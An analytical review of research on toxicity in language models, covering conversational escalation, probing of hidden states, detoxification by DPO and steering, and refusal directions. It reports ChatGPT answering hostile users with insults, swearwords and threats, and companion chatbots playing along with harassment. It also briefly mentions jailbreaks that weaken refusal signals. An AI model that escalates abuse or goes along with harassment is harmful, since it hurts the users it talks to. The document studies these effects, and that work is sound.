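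In a conversation, the other party's words also become part of the model's input. Vittorio Tantucci and Jonathan Culpeper of Lancaster University had ChatGPT take part in five real arguments over parking spaces, turn by turn, with everything said so far in its context. According to the university's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, ChatGPT often answered with sarcasm, and as the disputes went on it produced insults, swearwords and threats. Some of its replies were more impolite than the human ones, though Euronews (2026) reports that ChatGPT was less impolite than the people overall. Euronews also reports that, according to OpenAI, the model was GPT-4o, which is no longer available.

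The people in these disputes were hostile, and ChatGPT was playing a part in the quarrel. It may have escalated in response to their latest words, the whole argument or its own earlier replies. Removing its replies from the context before each turn would show how much they contributed to the escalation.

More recent models often withdraw when users abuse them. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang et al., 2026) tested eight models in July 2026 on harmless tasks from a user who became more abusive over five turns. At the fifth turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended the exchange unconditionally in 24 of 48 conversations, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 15. Claude Fable 5 never did, but it usually withdrew while offering to resume. Grok 4.5 kept working in 44 of 48.

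Across all eight models, such endings occurred in none of the first three turns, in 4 of 384 replies at the fourth turn and in 62 of 384 at the fifth. The user's messages also became harsher, so this timing doesn't isolate the effect of the conversation history. After saying it was leaving at the fourth turn, a model did so again at the fifth in only one of the four conversations. Guey and colleagues had no category for hostile replies, so their results can't show whether any model insulted the user back.

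Companion chatbots seem more likely to go along with harmful messages. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) reports that their replies became more harmful after users sent such messages, and that they played along with about 45 per cent of users' outbursts of harassment. The labels used to calculate the 45 per cent figure matched human judgments only 61 per cent of the time.

Users can also add toxicity as a conversation goes on. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) examined 777,453 English conversations from 2023 and found that insults and threats against the model accumulated over a session. The study's word-matching detector was unreliable, since only 30 per cent of the insults it flagged in an audited sample were real insults.

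### Measuring the feedback curve

None of these studies measured p(s) for toxic text directly. The usual 20-token continuations of RealToxicityPrompts can't be used to measure it, because they often end before a second sentence.

The simplest way to measure this would be to sample several hundred long continuations of one prompt from a base model and score each sentence for toxicity. The average scores of the first, second and tenth sentences would show whether toxicity grows or fades. The spread of scores also matters, because if the curve is S-shaped, the continuations should separate into a mild group and a hostile group, which an average would hide.

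A more direct method is to write ten-sentence contexts with zero, one, two or more toxic sentences, and sample the next sentence many times for each. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) used a similar design with two speech models. The more often the researchers inserted the word "purple", the more often the models said it over the next 20 seconds. For toxicity, the inserted sentences should vary in wording, or the experiment will mostly measure exact copying. Changing the length of the context while keeping s fixed would separate the effect of the number of toxic sentences from the effect of their share. Near a threshold, the experiment would need many samples, since telling a 37 per cent chance from a 33 per cent share takes about 700.

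To test whether the model's own insults make its later text more toxic, a researcher could replace the first toxic sentence it writes with a calm one on the same subject, then sample the rest again. A cruder method is to remove the model's earlier sentences, which has worked when the feedback came from mistakes rather than insults. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that a model's past mistakes in a long task led to more mistakes, and that keeping only its most recent turns in the context greatly improved its accuracy. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises related findings that larger models had the same problem but models that reasoned before answering didn't. It isn't known whether reasoning would also weaken feedback from insults.

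Comparing models with people requires the human curve, which may differ between groups of people. *Modelling the Spread of Toxicity and Exploring its Mitigation* (2025) sorts social media users into amplifiers, attenuators and copycats by comparing the toxicity they send with the toxicity they receive. How much users raise or lower the toxicity also depends on how toxic the incoming text is. An average over all three groups could look like a straight line even if some people escalate sharply.

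Experiments on conversations need one more control, because replies can differ from opening posts for reasons unrelated to escalation. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) describes a simulated forum where toxicity seemed to rise with depth in a thread (correlation 0.122). Shuffling the depths of the replies gave correlations of 0.121 to 0.127, so the apparent rise came entirely from the difference between opening posts and replies. However, the simulated users kept no memory between actions, which removed one way their own insults could have influenced what they wrote later.

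## What probes find inside models given toxic prompts

The experiments on feedback examine only a model's input and output text. Probes can show what information about toxicity the model's hidden states contain. The largest study to use probes on toxic prompts is by Waldis and colleagues. They call their method aligned probing because it relates a model's output to its hidden states from the same run.

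### How aligned probing works

The method uses the 22,000 prompts and the 25 continuations of each that also produced the study's EMT scores. As the model reads a prompt and writes, the researchers record the hidden state of every token at every layer. At each layer ℓ, they average the states over the n tokens of the prompt:

h̄(ℓ) = (1/n) Σ hᵢ(ℓ)

They do the same for the tokens of the continuation, so each text yields one vector per layer, whatever its length. A linear probe, t̂ = w·h̄ + b, learns to predict a toxicity score from this vector. Encoding strength is the correlation between the predicted and true scores. Its square is the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, so a strength of 0.83 means 69 per cent and 0.67 means 45 per cent. Each measurement uses 20 probes, one for each combination of four data splits and five random starting points, to show how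 stable the result is.

The four cases differ in which states the probe reads and which score it predicts. The last column gives the highest strength at any layer, averaged over six types of toxicity and six base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Case | States averaged over | Score to predict | Peak strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Prompt | Toxicity of the prompt | 0.83 |
| Forward | Continuation | Toxicity of the prompt | 0.73 |
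| Output | Continuation | Toxicity of the continuation | 0.72 |
| Backward | Prompt | Highest toxicity among the 25 continuations | 0.67 |

The Backward probe has to predict a summary of all 25 continuations because the hidden states over the prompt are the same for each of them.

### Which layers encode toxicity most strongly

Encoding strength peaked in the first third of the layers, declined gradually in the middle third and kept falling after that. It also varied more across the 20 probes in later layers. Layers 1 and 23 had similar average strength, but the standard deviation was 0.006 at layer 1 and 0.038 at layer 23.

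Probes detected types of toxicity that depend on single words more easily than threats, and detection peaked at earlier layers. It peaked in the lower layers for sexually explicit language and at layer 7 for identity attacks. This order makes sense if a model can register an obscene word almost immediately but needs several layers of attention to combine the words of an attack on a group.

Strength rose more slowly in the Forward case, taking six layers to pass 0.60. Waldis and colleagues infer from the delay that attention gradually carries information about the prompt's toxicity into the continuation. That is plausible, but copying also makes the continuation resemble the prompt, so a probe could recover part of the prompt's toxicity from the continuation's words. Fitting a probe to those words alone would show how much of the 0.73 requires attention to the prompt.

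Output strength was lower than Input strength, which Waldis and colleagues interpret as a weakness in how models represent the toxicity of their own text. The labels could also explain the gap, because Perspective's toxicity scores seem less reliable on machine-written text, and noisier scores are harder to predict from any hidden state.

The Backward result also needs to be compared with a prediction from the prompt's toxicity score alone. In the base models of *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, that score has a correlation of 0.65 with the toxicity of a single continuation, so a probe that recovered only the prompt's toxicity might come close to 0.67. The probe would have to beat that prediction to show that the prompt's hidden states contain anything more about the coming text.

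Wehner and Fritz (2025) found the clearest signal much later in the network. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, they averaged hidden states over the responses of Gemma-3-1B, a small base model, as in the Output case. Their probes worked best at layer 20, well past the middle, though each had only 500 training examples.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) probed Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at the last token of each text. They could separate toxic sentences from cleaned-up versions in early layers of both models, but in Gemma the average probe score of the toxic sentences rose most steeply at layer 22. They distinguish between layers that build up a signal and layers that only retain it. Part of the late rise may occur because the score is a product with the hidden state, and hidden states tend to grow larger in magnitude in later layers.

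Probes may therefore be able to detect toxicity in a model's early layers even if it becomes more prominent in later ones. An early peak in encoding strength doesn't conflict with Lee and colleagues' successful probe of GPT-2 medium's last layer.

### Changes during training

Waldis and colleagues also followed OLMo through six earlier stages of its training. By 100,000 steps, encoding strength was close to its final level, and later training mainly made the probes agree more. Output toxicity also rose mostly before 100,000 steps. Averaging their published scores over the six types gives an EMT after toxic prompts of 0.50 at the first stage, 0.57 at 100,000 steps and 0.58 at the end.

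Instruction tuning had little effect on the lower layers. In the upper layers, it made the prompt's toxicity easier for probes to detect and the output's toxicity harder to detect. These changes were largest in the Forward and Backward cases. The differences were greatest for threats and insults.

The Backward change is hard to interpret because the tuned models' continuations were much milder. If their toxicity scores vary less from prompt to prompt, a probe has less variation to predict, and its correlation can fall even if the hidden states are equally informative. Reduced variation can't explain the Forward change, since the prompts and their scores were the same for both kinds of model. But a tuned model may answer a hostile prompt with a refusal or a stock phrase, and a probe could then use the polite reply to predict that the prompt was toxic.

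The wording of the continuation instruction had little effect on encoding strength in the tuned models. Across four instructions, two of them identical as printed, encoding strength varied by about 0.001 in the Input case and 0.02 in the Output case. Storing OLMo's weights at lower precision, down to four bits each, also made almost no difference.

DPO had a larger effect. Waldis and colleagues tested three models that Li and colleagues had trained with DPO to be less toxic. EMT after toxic prompts fell from 0.63 to 0.33 in Llama-2, from 0.63 to 0.29 in Llama-3, and from 0.37 to 0.18 in Aya-23, which was already instruction-tuned. Encoding strength fell in all four cases and at every depth, most in the upper layers. Probes also became worse at recovering the number of words in the prompt, so the loss wasn't specific to toxicity.

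Lee and colleagues describe DPO as a small shift in the residual stream. A shift that was the same for every text would not affect a newly trained probe, because the probe's constant b would absorb it. The loss of encoding strength must therefore come from changes that differ between texts.

How developers choose the training pairs may matter too. Wehner and Fritz applied DPO to Gemma-3-1B, using either an ordinary text classifier or toxicity probes to pick the preferred and rejected responses. They then trained new probes and measured their AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random toxic response above a random non-toxic one.

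| Pairs chosen by | Toxic responses after DPO (%) | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15 | 0.992 |

Before DPO, 23 per cent of responses were toxic. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing pairs with a probe encourages the model to preserve the features the probe reads, but they ran each version only once and describe the results as noisy. The classifier version also left the fewest toxic responses, and if those were borderline cases, they would have been hard for any probe to separate from non-toxic ones.

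### Two correlations with toxic output

Waldis and colleagues compared types of toxicity and found that those encoded more strongly in a model's hidden states also have a higher expected maximum toxicity (EMT) in its output. The correlations reach up to 0.81 in the Input case, 0.77 in Forward and Output, and 0.69 in Backward.

The second comparison is across models, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models. In the Forward case, models that encode the prompt's toxicity more strongly tend to have a lower EMT, with a correlation that reaches −0.89 after toxic prompts. In the Backward case, the correlation is positive, at 0.71, so less toxic models tend to encode less about the toxicity of their upcoming output. The two comparisons can have opposite signs without contradicting each other because the first varies the type of toxicity and the second varies the model.

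The comparison between types is very uncertain because there are only six types. If each type counts as one independent observation, the usual 95 per cent interval for a correlation of 0.81 runs from about zero to 0.98. The true uncertainty is greater still, because the layer was chosen for having the highest correlation.

EMT also correlates with a simpler property of the dataset, the prompts' average score for each type of toxicity. This average is 0.19 for general toxicity, 0.12 for profanity and only 0.04 for threats. Across the six types, its correlation with EMT is 0.71 after toxic prompts and 0.93 after non-toxic ones. Types that score higher in the data may give the probes more examples to learn from and also be more common in what models write. If so, encoding strength and toxic output would rise together without either causing the other.

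The comparison between models has 12 data points, but they form two clusters. EMT after toxic prompts ranges from 0.58 to 0.63 in the base models and from 0.21 to 0.42 in the tuned ones. Whether a model is tuned correlates with EMT at −0.94, more strongly than encoding strength does (−0.89). Anything that instruction tuning reliably changes would therefore correlate strongly with toxicity here. A more informative test would use only tuned models, whose EMT varies enough to compare, and preferably more than these six.

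### Skipping layers in OLMo

To test whether encoding the prompt's toxicity makes output milder, Waldis and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in the base version of OLMo and measured the toxicity of the continuations. Because the experiment required a lot of computation, they tested only this model and only layers 2 to 10, where encoding is particularly strong.

EMT rose by an average of 2.0, with the largest rise, 6.2, at layer 7. For profanity alone, it rose by as much as 16.0, while threats increased only slightly. The researchers conclude that information about the prompt's toxicity causally helps a model write less toxic text.

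The study doesn't give a unit for these increases, and they are too large for the scale from 0 to 1 that it uses for EMT elsewhere. They are probably in hundredths. OLMo's EMT after toxic prompts is 0.58, so skipping a layer would raise it to about 0.60 on average and to 0.64 for layer 7. If the increases are instead percentages of the original value, the results would be about 0.59 and 0.62. Either way, the effect is small except for profanity.

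It is also unclear whether skipping a layer removes the information in question. Skipping layer ℓ leaves

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1)

so everything that earlier layers wrote is still there. Encoding strength at layer 7 describes the whole stream at that point, most of which comes from earlier layers. A probe might read the prompt's toxicity almost as well after the skip as before it. The missing layer would also have contributed grammar, word meanings and whatever else it computes.

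General damage could therefore explain the rise. EMT is sensitive to such damage because it takes the highest of 25 scores. Suppose the scores for one prompt are normally distributed with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The highest of 25 then averages about 0.59. If the damaged model writes more erratically and the standard deviation grows to 0.17, the highest averages about 0.63, even though the average continuation is no more toxic.

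Damaging a model can raise or lower its toxicity score. Beniwal and Singh's heavy edits cut the share of unsafe outputs to zero in Llama-3.2-3B but raised it by 21 percentage points in Gemma-2-2B, whose perplexity rose from 29.9 to 1,744.6. Skipping one of OLMo's 32 layers is a much milder change, but it could also shift the score, though by less.

The nearest thing to a control in the OLMo experiment is the comparison between types of toxicity. The effect was larger for profanity than for threats, which fits the study's finding that encoding and output are more strongly linked for types that depend on single words. But damage to the model could produce the same difference, since a model is more likely to write a swearword by accident than a threat.

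Waldis and colleagues do not report measuring fluency, skipping layers outside the chosen range, or running new probes after a skip. Skipping layers where toxicity is harder for probes to detect would show whether the rise depends on encoding strength. A more precise experiment would remove only the toxicity direction from the hidden states, leaving each layer's other computations in place, and compare the result with removing a random direction. It should also cover more than one model, because *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* found that an intervention that works in one model can fail in another.

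### Word lists and other shortcuts

A probe can reach a high correlation by memorising its training data or by relying on something that merely accompanies toxicity. Waldis and colleagues checked for memorisation with a control task, an idea from John Hewitt and Percy Liang, in which they trained the same probes on randomly shuffled toxicity scores. These probes did far worse than those trained on the true scores, so the high correlation wasn't simply due to probes powerful enough to fit any set of scores.

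The second check, which follows Elena Voita and Ivan Titov, measures compression: how short a message could convey the toxicity scores to someone who already has the hidden states. A strong, regular relationship between the states and the scores allows a short message. Compression also peaked in the early layers, so the peak is less likely to be an artefact of using correlations.

Neither check can distinguish toxicity from features that often accompany it, such as swearwords, informal spelling and certain topics. The hidden states also retain these features, and shuffling the scores makes them useless as cues, so a probe that detected only swearwords would pass both checks.

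A list of toxic words might do nearly as well as the early-layer probes. A probe on the average of the tokens' starting vectors e, before any layer has added to them, computes

t̂ = w·h̄(0) + b = (1/n) Σ (w·eᵢ) + b

Since w·e is a fixed number for each token, this probe is equivalent to a word list. It looks up each token's number, averages these numbers and adds the constant b. If "idiot" has the value 3.5, all other words have the value 0 and b is 0.1, the seven-word sentence "Only an idiot parks across two spaces" scores 0.6, while "I know where you park at night" scores 0.1.

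The probes probably recover more than a word list could, because later layers can take context into account and encoding strength rises at first. How much more is unknown, because Waldis and colleagues don't report a word-list baseline. One would be easy to add, and the difference between its correlation and a later layer's would estimate how much information the model draws from context. That difference should be larger for threats and identity attacks than for profanity.

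A word list might classify sentences about as well as the probes that Palit and colleagues trained. Their training data paired toxic sentences with rewrites that kept the meaning but removed the toxicity. They argue that this stops a probe from relying on topic words, but the rewrites also remove the toxic words, so those words still separate the two groups. The probes correctly classified 90.0 per cent of new sentences in Gemma and 90.9 per cent in Llama.

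To find what produced Gemma's probe scores, Palit and colleagues replaced its MLP layers with a transcoder, a network that reproduces their output as a sum of a few features, much as a sparse autoencoder does for a hidden state. Two first-layer features accounted for most of the toxicity signal. One responds to derogatory words about intelligence or sanity and appeared in about half of the prompts. The other responds to strong expletives and slurs. Much of the probe's score, at least in this model, therefore comes from recognising particular kinds of words.

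### Averages and directions

Averaging over tokens also hides which tokens carry the information. A prompt's average includes the hidden state at "idiot", so a probe can detect toxicity from it even if no information about the insult has reached "neighbour". The Input result therefore can't show whether the hidden state at the comma or at "neighbour" holds a general signal of hostility, but probes at single positions could.

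*Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) is more selective about which tokens it uses from continuations. It removes one token at a time, rescores the text, and keeps the token's final-layer hidden state only if the removal lowers the toxicity score enough. This avoids diluting an insult with the neutral words around it. But the method would tend to miss a threat made of ordinary words, where no single removal changes the score much, and it excludes neutral tokens that might store a summary of the text.

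Layers that encode toxicity well can still encode it differently. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) compares the directions of toxicity probes trained at several layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The directions were moderately similar between neighbouring layers and agreed more in the late layers, but most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The researchers conclude that the representation of toxicity rotates as it passes through the network, which would count against the single set of directions that Duan and colleagues describe.

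But low similarity between probes at different layers is weak evidence of such a rotation. Wehner and Fritz trained ten probes at the same layer on different samples and found that the probes' directions also had low similarity. When many directions separate the training examples about equally well, which one a probe learns depends partly on the sample. Comparisons between layers should therefore use the variation among probes within one layer as a baseline.

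### Readable toxicity and the next word

Palit and colleagues come closest to testing whether the toxicity a probe reads affects what the model writes next. For each prompt, they traced one set of features that raised the probe's score and another that raised the logit of the most likely next token. They then ablated the features found only in the first set, only in the second, or in both. These are the results for Gemma:

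| Features ablated | Average number | Probe score (102.5 before) | Prompts where the top token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe only | about 190 | 41.3 | 0% |
| Next token only | about 347 | 101.8 | 100% |
| Both | about 166 | 36.5 | 38% |

They conclude that models use separate mechanisms to represent a concept and to produce output. The first two rows are less surprising than they look, because the method grouped features by which of the two targets they influenced. The third row shows considerable overlap. Ablating the shared features lowered the probe score most and also changed the top token in more than a third of prompts. In Llama-3.2-1B, ablating them changed the top token in 78 per cent of prompts but slightly raised the probe score, so the overlap may work differently in that model.

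The most likely token is also a poor measure of toxic copying. After "my neighbour is such a", ablating the probe's features might cut the total probability of insults from 20 to 4 per cent without changing the most likely word. The table would show no change, but with 25 continuations sampled per prompt, the chance of at least one insult at that position would fall from over 99 to 64 per cent.

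## How well the probing results fit each explanation

Waldis and colleagues write that models copy and amplify a prompt's toxicity because they encode it strongly. They also write that the models that encode toxicity most strongly are the least toxic. These claims seem to conflict, because if strong encoding led to copying, the models with the strongest encoding should be the most toxic.

The correlations themselves are compatible, because the positive one compares types of toxicity and the negative one (−0.89 at its strongest) compares models. Both patterns appear in this invented example:

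| | Profanity: encoding | Profanity: toxicity | Threats: encoding | Threats: toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Model C | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

In every model, profanity is encoded more strongly than threats and has higher toxicity. From Model A to Model C, encoding gets stronger but toxicity falls for both types. These two patterns may have different causes. Profanity could be easier both to encode and to write because it depends on single words, while Model C could have had more training in polite answers.

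The example removes the contradiction but doesn't tell us whether encoding the prompt's toxicity makes a model more toxic, less toxic or neither.

### Recognition can feed restraint

Encoding could have both effects, depending on training. To continue a hostile prompt in the same tone, a model needs some internal signal that the prompt is hostile. It needs the same signal to respond more mildly to hostile prompts in particular. Suppose the signal has strength x, some components use it to raise the logits of insults by c·x, and others use it to lower them by r·x. The net change is

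change in logit = (c − r)·x

As an invented example, suppose c is 2 in both a base model and its tuned version, and r is 0.5 in the base model and 2.5 in the tuned one. If recognition improves so that x rises from 1 to 1.5, the base model becomes more toxic, because the signal multiplies the odds of an insult by 9.5 instead of 4.5. The tuned model becomes less toxic, because the signal multiplies the odds by 0.47 instead of 0.61.

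Models trained to refuse harmful requests seem to do so because they recognize the harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared hidden states at the last token of the user's request with those a few tokens later, after the chat format's markers. At each position, they separately averaged the states for refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones. Then they checked which average was closer to the states for the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it accepted and harmless ones it refused.

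Harmful requests that the model wrongly accepted were closer to the harmful group at the end of the request, but closer to the accepted group after the markers. Harmless requests that it wrongly refused were closer to the harmless group at the end of the request, but closer to the refused group after the markers. The hidden states therefore seem to encode mainly harmfulness at the end of the request and the decision to refuse after the markers. Removing the markers from the prompt cut refusals of harmful requests from 96 to 58.9 per cent in Llama-3-Instruct, and by less in the other two models.

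Zhao and colleagues also computed a harmfulness direction as a difference of means. Adding it to the hidden states for harmless requests made the models refuse them, which is direct evidence that recognition of harm can lead to restraint. In another test, they gave the models harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and asked whether each request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to an affirmative one, while adding the refusal direction tended to leave it at "No". They conclude that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm. This conclusion is less convincing, because a direction that promotes refusals may also promote the word "No", whether or not it changes the judgement.

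A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply with it. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left most of the harmfulness signal in place, and fine-tuning the models to accept harmful requests barely changed how they represented harmfulness.

The components linked to refusal also come later in the network than the layers where probes detect toxicity best. *Tripwire* (2026) selected 2,500 "safety neurons" in each of three models and found almost none in the early layers. They were most numerous in layers 12 to 16 of Llama-2 and Llama-3.1, and most of Qwen2.5-7B's were in layers 15 to 21. We would expect this order if refusal depends on earlier detection of toxicity, but the order doesn't prove that it does.

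All of this evidence concerns requests for harmful help, which can be polite. Refusing such a request also differs from completing a hostile sentence with mild text. The results therefore make restraint based on toxicity plausible but do not demonstrate it.

### Toxic training data and later detoxification

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on toxicity itself in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They proposed that a model with more toxic text in its pretraining data would represent toxicity more clearly and so be easier to detoxify.

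They based this on an experiment with a tiny transformer. A model usually has more features to represent than its hidden states have dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap. For a feature i with a direction vᵢ of length 1, they defined entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ·vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

The transformer had four dimensions to represent 12 features, each a short repeating sequence. When some sequences were rare in the training data, their directions overlapped heavily with others. As the researchers added examples of the rare sequences, the overlap fell towards the level of the common ones, about 0.8. If toxicity is similarly rare in filtered web text, its direction may overlap with those of unrelated concepts, and pushing a model away from toxicity would also disturb those concepts.

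The researchers then trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, from scratch. They used the same amount of C4, a filtered collection of web text, for every version. They varied the share of added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in steps from 0 to 25 per cent of the data, and trained each version twice.

To measure encoding, they fitted a probe to the output of each attention head at the last token of 8,960 texts that people had labelled toxic or not. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the version with 25 per cent 4chan data than in the one with none (95 per cent interval 0.67 to 1.18), but the version with 4chan data also had more heads with very accurate probes. They also listed the 50 tokens closest to the direction of each version's best residual-stream probe. About 11 were toxic with 4chan data and 6 without it.

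The next table compares the toxicity of continuations on RealToxicityPrompts, scored from 0 to 100. Steering here means shifting the outputs of 30 attention heads away from toxicity during generation.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | 10% 4chan data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Medium steering | 20.4 | 14.3 |
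| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Without treatment, the model trained on some 4chan data was much more toxic than the model trained only on clean data, but after every treatment it was less toxic. The formula with c and r predicts this reversal when a clearer signal first helps the model copy toxicity and then helps it show restraint. With 20 per cent 4chan data, however, toxicity after DPO rose again to 16.0.

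The steering results are weaker evidence than they seem because the same setting damaged the two models to different degrees. Strong steering raised the loss on ordinary text from 2.60 to 2.88 in the clean model and from 2.62 to 3.23 in the 4chan model. It is fairer to compare settings with a similar loss. Medium steering of the 4chan model gave a toxicity of 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, about the same as strong steering of the clean model, which gave 13.3 at 2.88. On prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about 13 demographic groups, the 4chan model was still clearly less toxic at these settings, scoring 8.2 against 19.8 for the clean model. The DPO comparison avoids this problem because the two models had almost equal losses after DPO, at 2.71 and 2.73.

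Li, Chen and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts optimised to produce harmful answers. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time on the 4chan model and 46 per cent on the clean one. With 200 prompts, that difference could be due to chance.

It is also uncertain whether clearer encoding made the model easier to detoxify. The 4chan data taught the model a recognisable writing style as well as a clearer representation of toxicity. Later training might suppress that style, which would lower toxicity sharply even if the representation had not become clearer. Still, the result is the best evidence so far that better encoding can accompany more toxicity before detoxification and less after it.

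### Weakening recognition in base models

If training creates most of the restraint, then weakening recognition in a base model should make it milder. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, found roughly this. They scored each MLP neuron by how well its response separated toxic from non-toxic sentences, using the AUC. They then multiplied the response of every neuron that scored above 0.5 by

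α = 1 − 2(AUC − 0.5)

The damping is stronger for neurons that detect toxicity better. A neuron with an AUC of 0.8 keeps 40 per cent of its response, and a perfect detector keeps none. In the base version of Mistral-7B, this damping lowered the toxicity score from 0.738 to 0.486 after toxic prompts and from 0.283 to 0.088 after non-toxic ones. In another base model, MPT-7B, damping random neurons left toxicity almost unchanged.

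These detectors seem to have contributed more to producing toxicity than to restraining it. But a neuron that promotes obscenities is probably active in obscene text, so it will also score well as a detector. The method may have worked by damping neurons that promote toxic words, in which case its success is little evidence about neurons that only detect them.

The layer-skipping test in OLMo, also a base model, had the opposite result. Skipping layers where toxicity is easy to detect made the model slightly more toxic. If this were a loss of restraint, OLMo would need to have learned restraint from ordinary text, perhaps from the calm replies people sometimes give to insults.

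The MPT-7B results make general damage to the model a more likely cause of the small rise in OLMo's toxicity. When Suau and colleagues halved the responses of the best detectors, toxicity fell for sets of up to about 4,000 neurons. Setting the responses to zero lowered toxicity only for small sets, and with more than 2,000 neurons it raised both toxicity and perplexity. Suppressing the same set of between 2,000 and about 4,000 neurons could therefore lower or raise toxicity, depending on how strongly they were suppressed. So the rise in OLMo is weak evidence that recognition was restraining toxicity.

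### Instruction tuning as a common cause

A simpler possible explanation for the negative correlation across models is instruction tuning, which could make models represent their prompts more thoroughly and, separately, teach them to write politely. Encoding would then rise and toxicity would fall without either affecting the other.

If tuning is the only link between them, the correlations should satisfy

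r(encoding, toxicity) = r(encoding, tuning) · r(tuning, toxicity)

Tuning correlates with toxicity at −0.94, so the observed correlation of −0.89 between encoding strength and toxicity would follow if tuning correlated with encoding strength at about 0.95. For that to happen, the encoding strengths of base and tuned models would have to have almost no overlap. This is more plausible given that −0.89 is the strongest correlation at any layer.

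Comparisons among the base models and among the tuned models give little support to a causal link. Waldis and colleagues report that Llama-2 encodes toxicity less strongly than Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, but the three base models have almost the same EMT after toxic prompts, at 0.62 to 0.63. Among the tuned models, Llama-2's chat version is the least toxic, at 0.21. OLMo's base version fits a causal link better, with strong encoding and the lowest EMT of any base model, at 0.58. But its developers had removed toxic text from its training data, which could have lowered its toxicity directly.

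Encoding and toxicity fell together in the three models that Waldis and colleagues tested after DPO, but other kinds of training can change one without a matching change in the other. Wehner and Fritz found that versions of DPO that left similar amounts of toxicity differed greatly in how well new probes could detect it. They also fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B on toxic comments, which raised the share of toxic responses from 22 to 38 per cent, and new probes still had an AUC of 0.958. These probes measured the toxicity of the responses, not of the prompts, and each experiment was a single run. But the results show that a model can become more or less toxic while its toxicity remains easy to detect.

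A common cause therefore explains the correlation of −0.89 at least as well as recognition does. Both explanations could be true, because tuning could strengthen the encoding of hostile prompts and also train restraint that depends on that encoding. But if tuning is the common cause, the correlation alone is not evidence of such restraint.

### Copied words or a general signal

If models mainly copy words, early layers should encode toxicity well, because they already contain information about individual words. The gap between models and people should also be largest for profanity. Waldis and colleagues found this, though their comparison with people isn't like for like. They also found that instruction tuning reduced toxicity most for types that depend on context, such as threats. This fits the copying explanation if tuning leaves ordinary copying intact, because toxicity that depends on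 single words should then be the hardest to remove.

The Forward case fits word copying poorly. If a model repeats insults from the prompt, the hidden states over its output should clearly encode the prompt's toxicity. Models that copy more should then have both stronger Forward encoding and more toxic output, but across models, stronger Forward encoding goes with less toxic output. Polite refusals could explain this, since a refusal also indicates that the prompt was toxic.

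We can't use the high Input strength to choose between the explanations, because it is an average over the prompt, which includes the toxic words themselves whatever the model later does with them.

A general signal seems to fit the Forward case better, because probes can recover the prompt's toxicity from the output states, though they could probably do so even if the model made no use of the prompt's hostility. As the model writes, its attention heads draw on the prompt for grammar, names and topic, and they can carry over information about an insult at the same time.

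Training gives mixed evidence for this explanation. DPO lowered both toxicity and Forward encoding, as we would expect if it weakened a signal that produces insults. Instruction tuning lowered toxicity but strengthened Forward encoding. A general signal can still explain this if tuned models use it to avoid toxic output. A head that only copies "idiot" can't explain it this way, because copying the word can't make the model avoid it. The negative relation between Forward encoding and toxicity across models would therefore favour a general signal over word copying if it were causal, but it favours neither if tuning causes both changes separately.

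### Early reading and late writing

The early peaks do not necessarily contradict the work of Lee and colleagues, who found many of the most toxic value vectors in the second half of GPT-2 medium. Probes show where toxicity can be detected, while value vectors show where neurons promote toxic words. These layers can be far apart, as they often are for sparse-autoencoder features. Waldis and colleagues similarly suggest that upper layers convert rich information from lower layers into a choice among words, losing some of it in the process.

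The results may also conflict partly because the methods differ. Lee and colleagues looked for value vectors that resembled a probe trained on the last layer. A late neuron's output reaches the last layer almost unchanged, so a late neuron that promotes insults is likely to resemble the probe. An early neuron can contribute just as much by activating later ones, without resembling the probe. The search is therefore more likely to find late neurons, while probes on averaged states do well in early layers, where toxic words are easy to detect.

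In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Beniwal and Singh found large differences between toxic and neutral text in both the early and the last MLP layers, as we would expect if the model had separate stages for reading and writing. In Llama-3.2-3B, only late layers showed large differences, so the pattern isn't general. The differences in the last layers could also arise because hidden states tend to grow in magnitude there.

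### What the prompt reveals about the output

In the Backward case, probes use the hidden states over the prompt to predict the most toxic of 25 continuations. This result fits speaker inference, because a model that had inferred a hostile writer would already have information about how that writer will continue. It also fits any other account in which the prompt influences the output. A prompt full of insults gives copying heads more to copy and strengthens a general toxicity signal, and either effect could let a probe predict a more toxic continuation from the prompt alone.

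Speaker inference explains the changes after instruction tuning more easily than simple copying does. In tuned models, the prompt's toxicity is easier to detect in the output states, but the prompt's states predict the output's toxicity less well. A tuned model could represent the prompt's writer as hostile and still write as a polite assistant. But training the model to avoid hostile words after hostile prompts would have the same effect, even if the model didn't represent a speaker at all.

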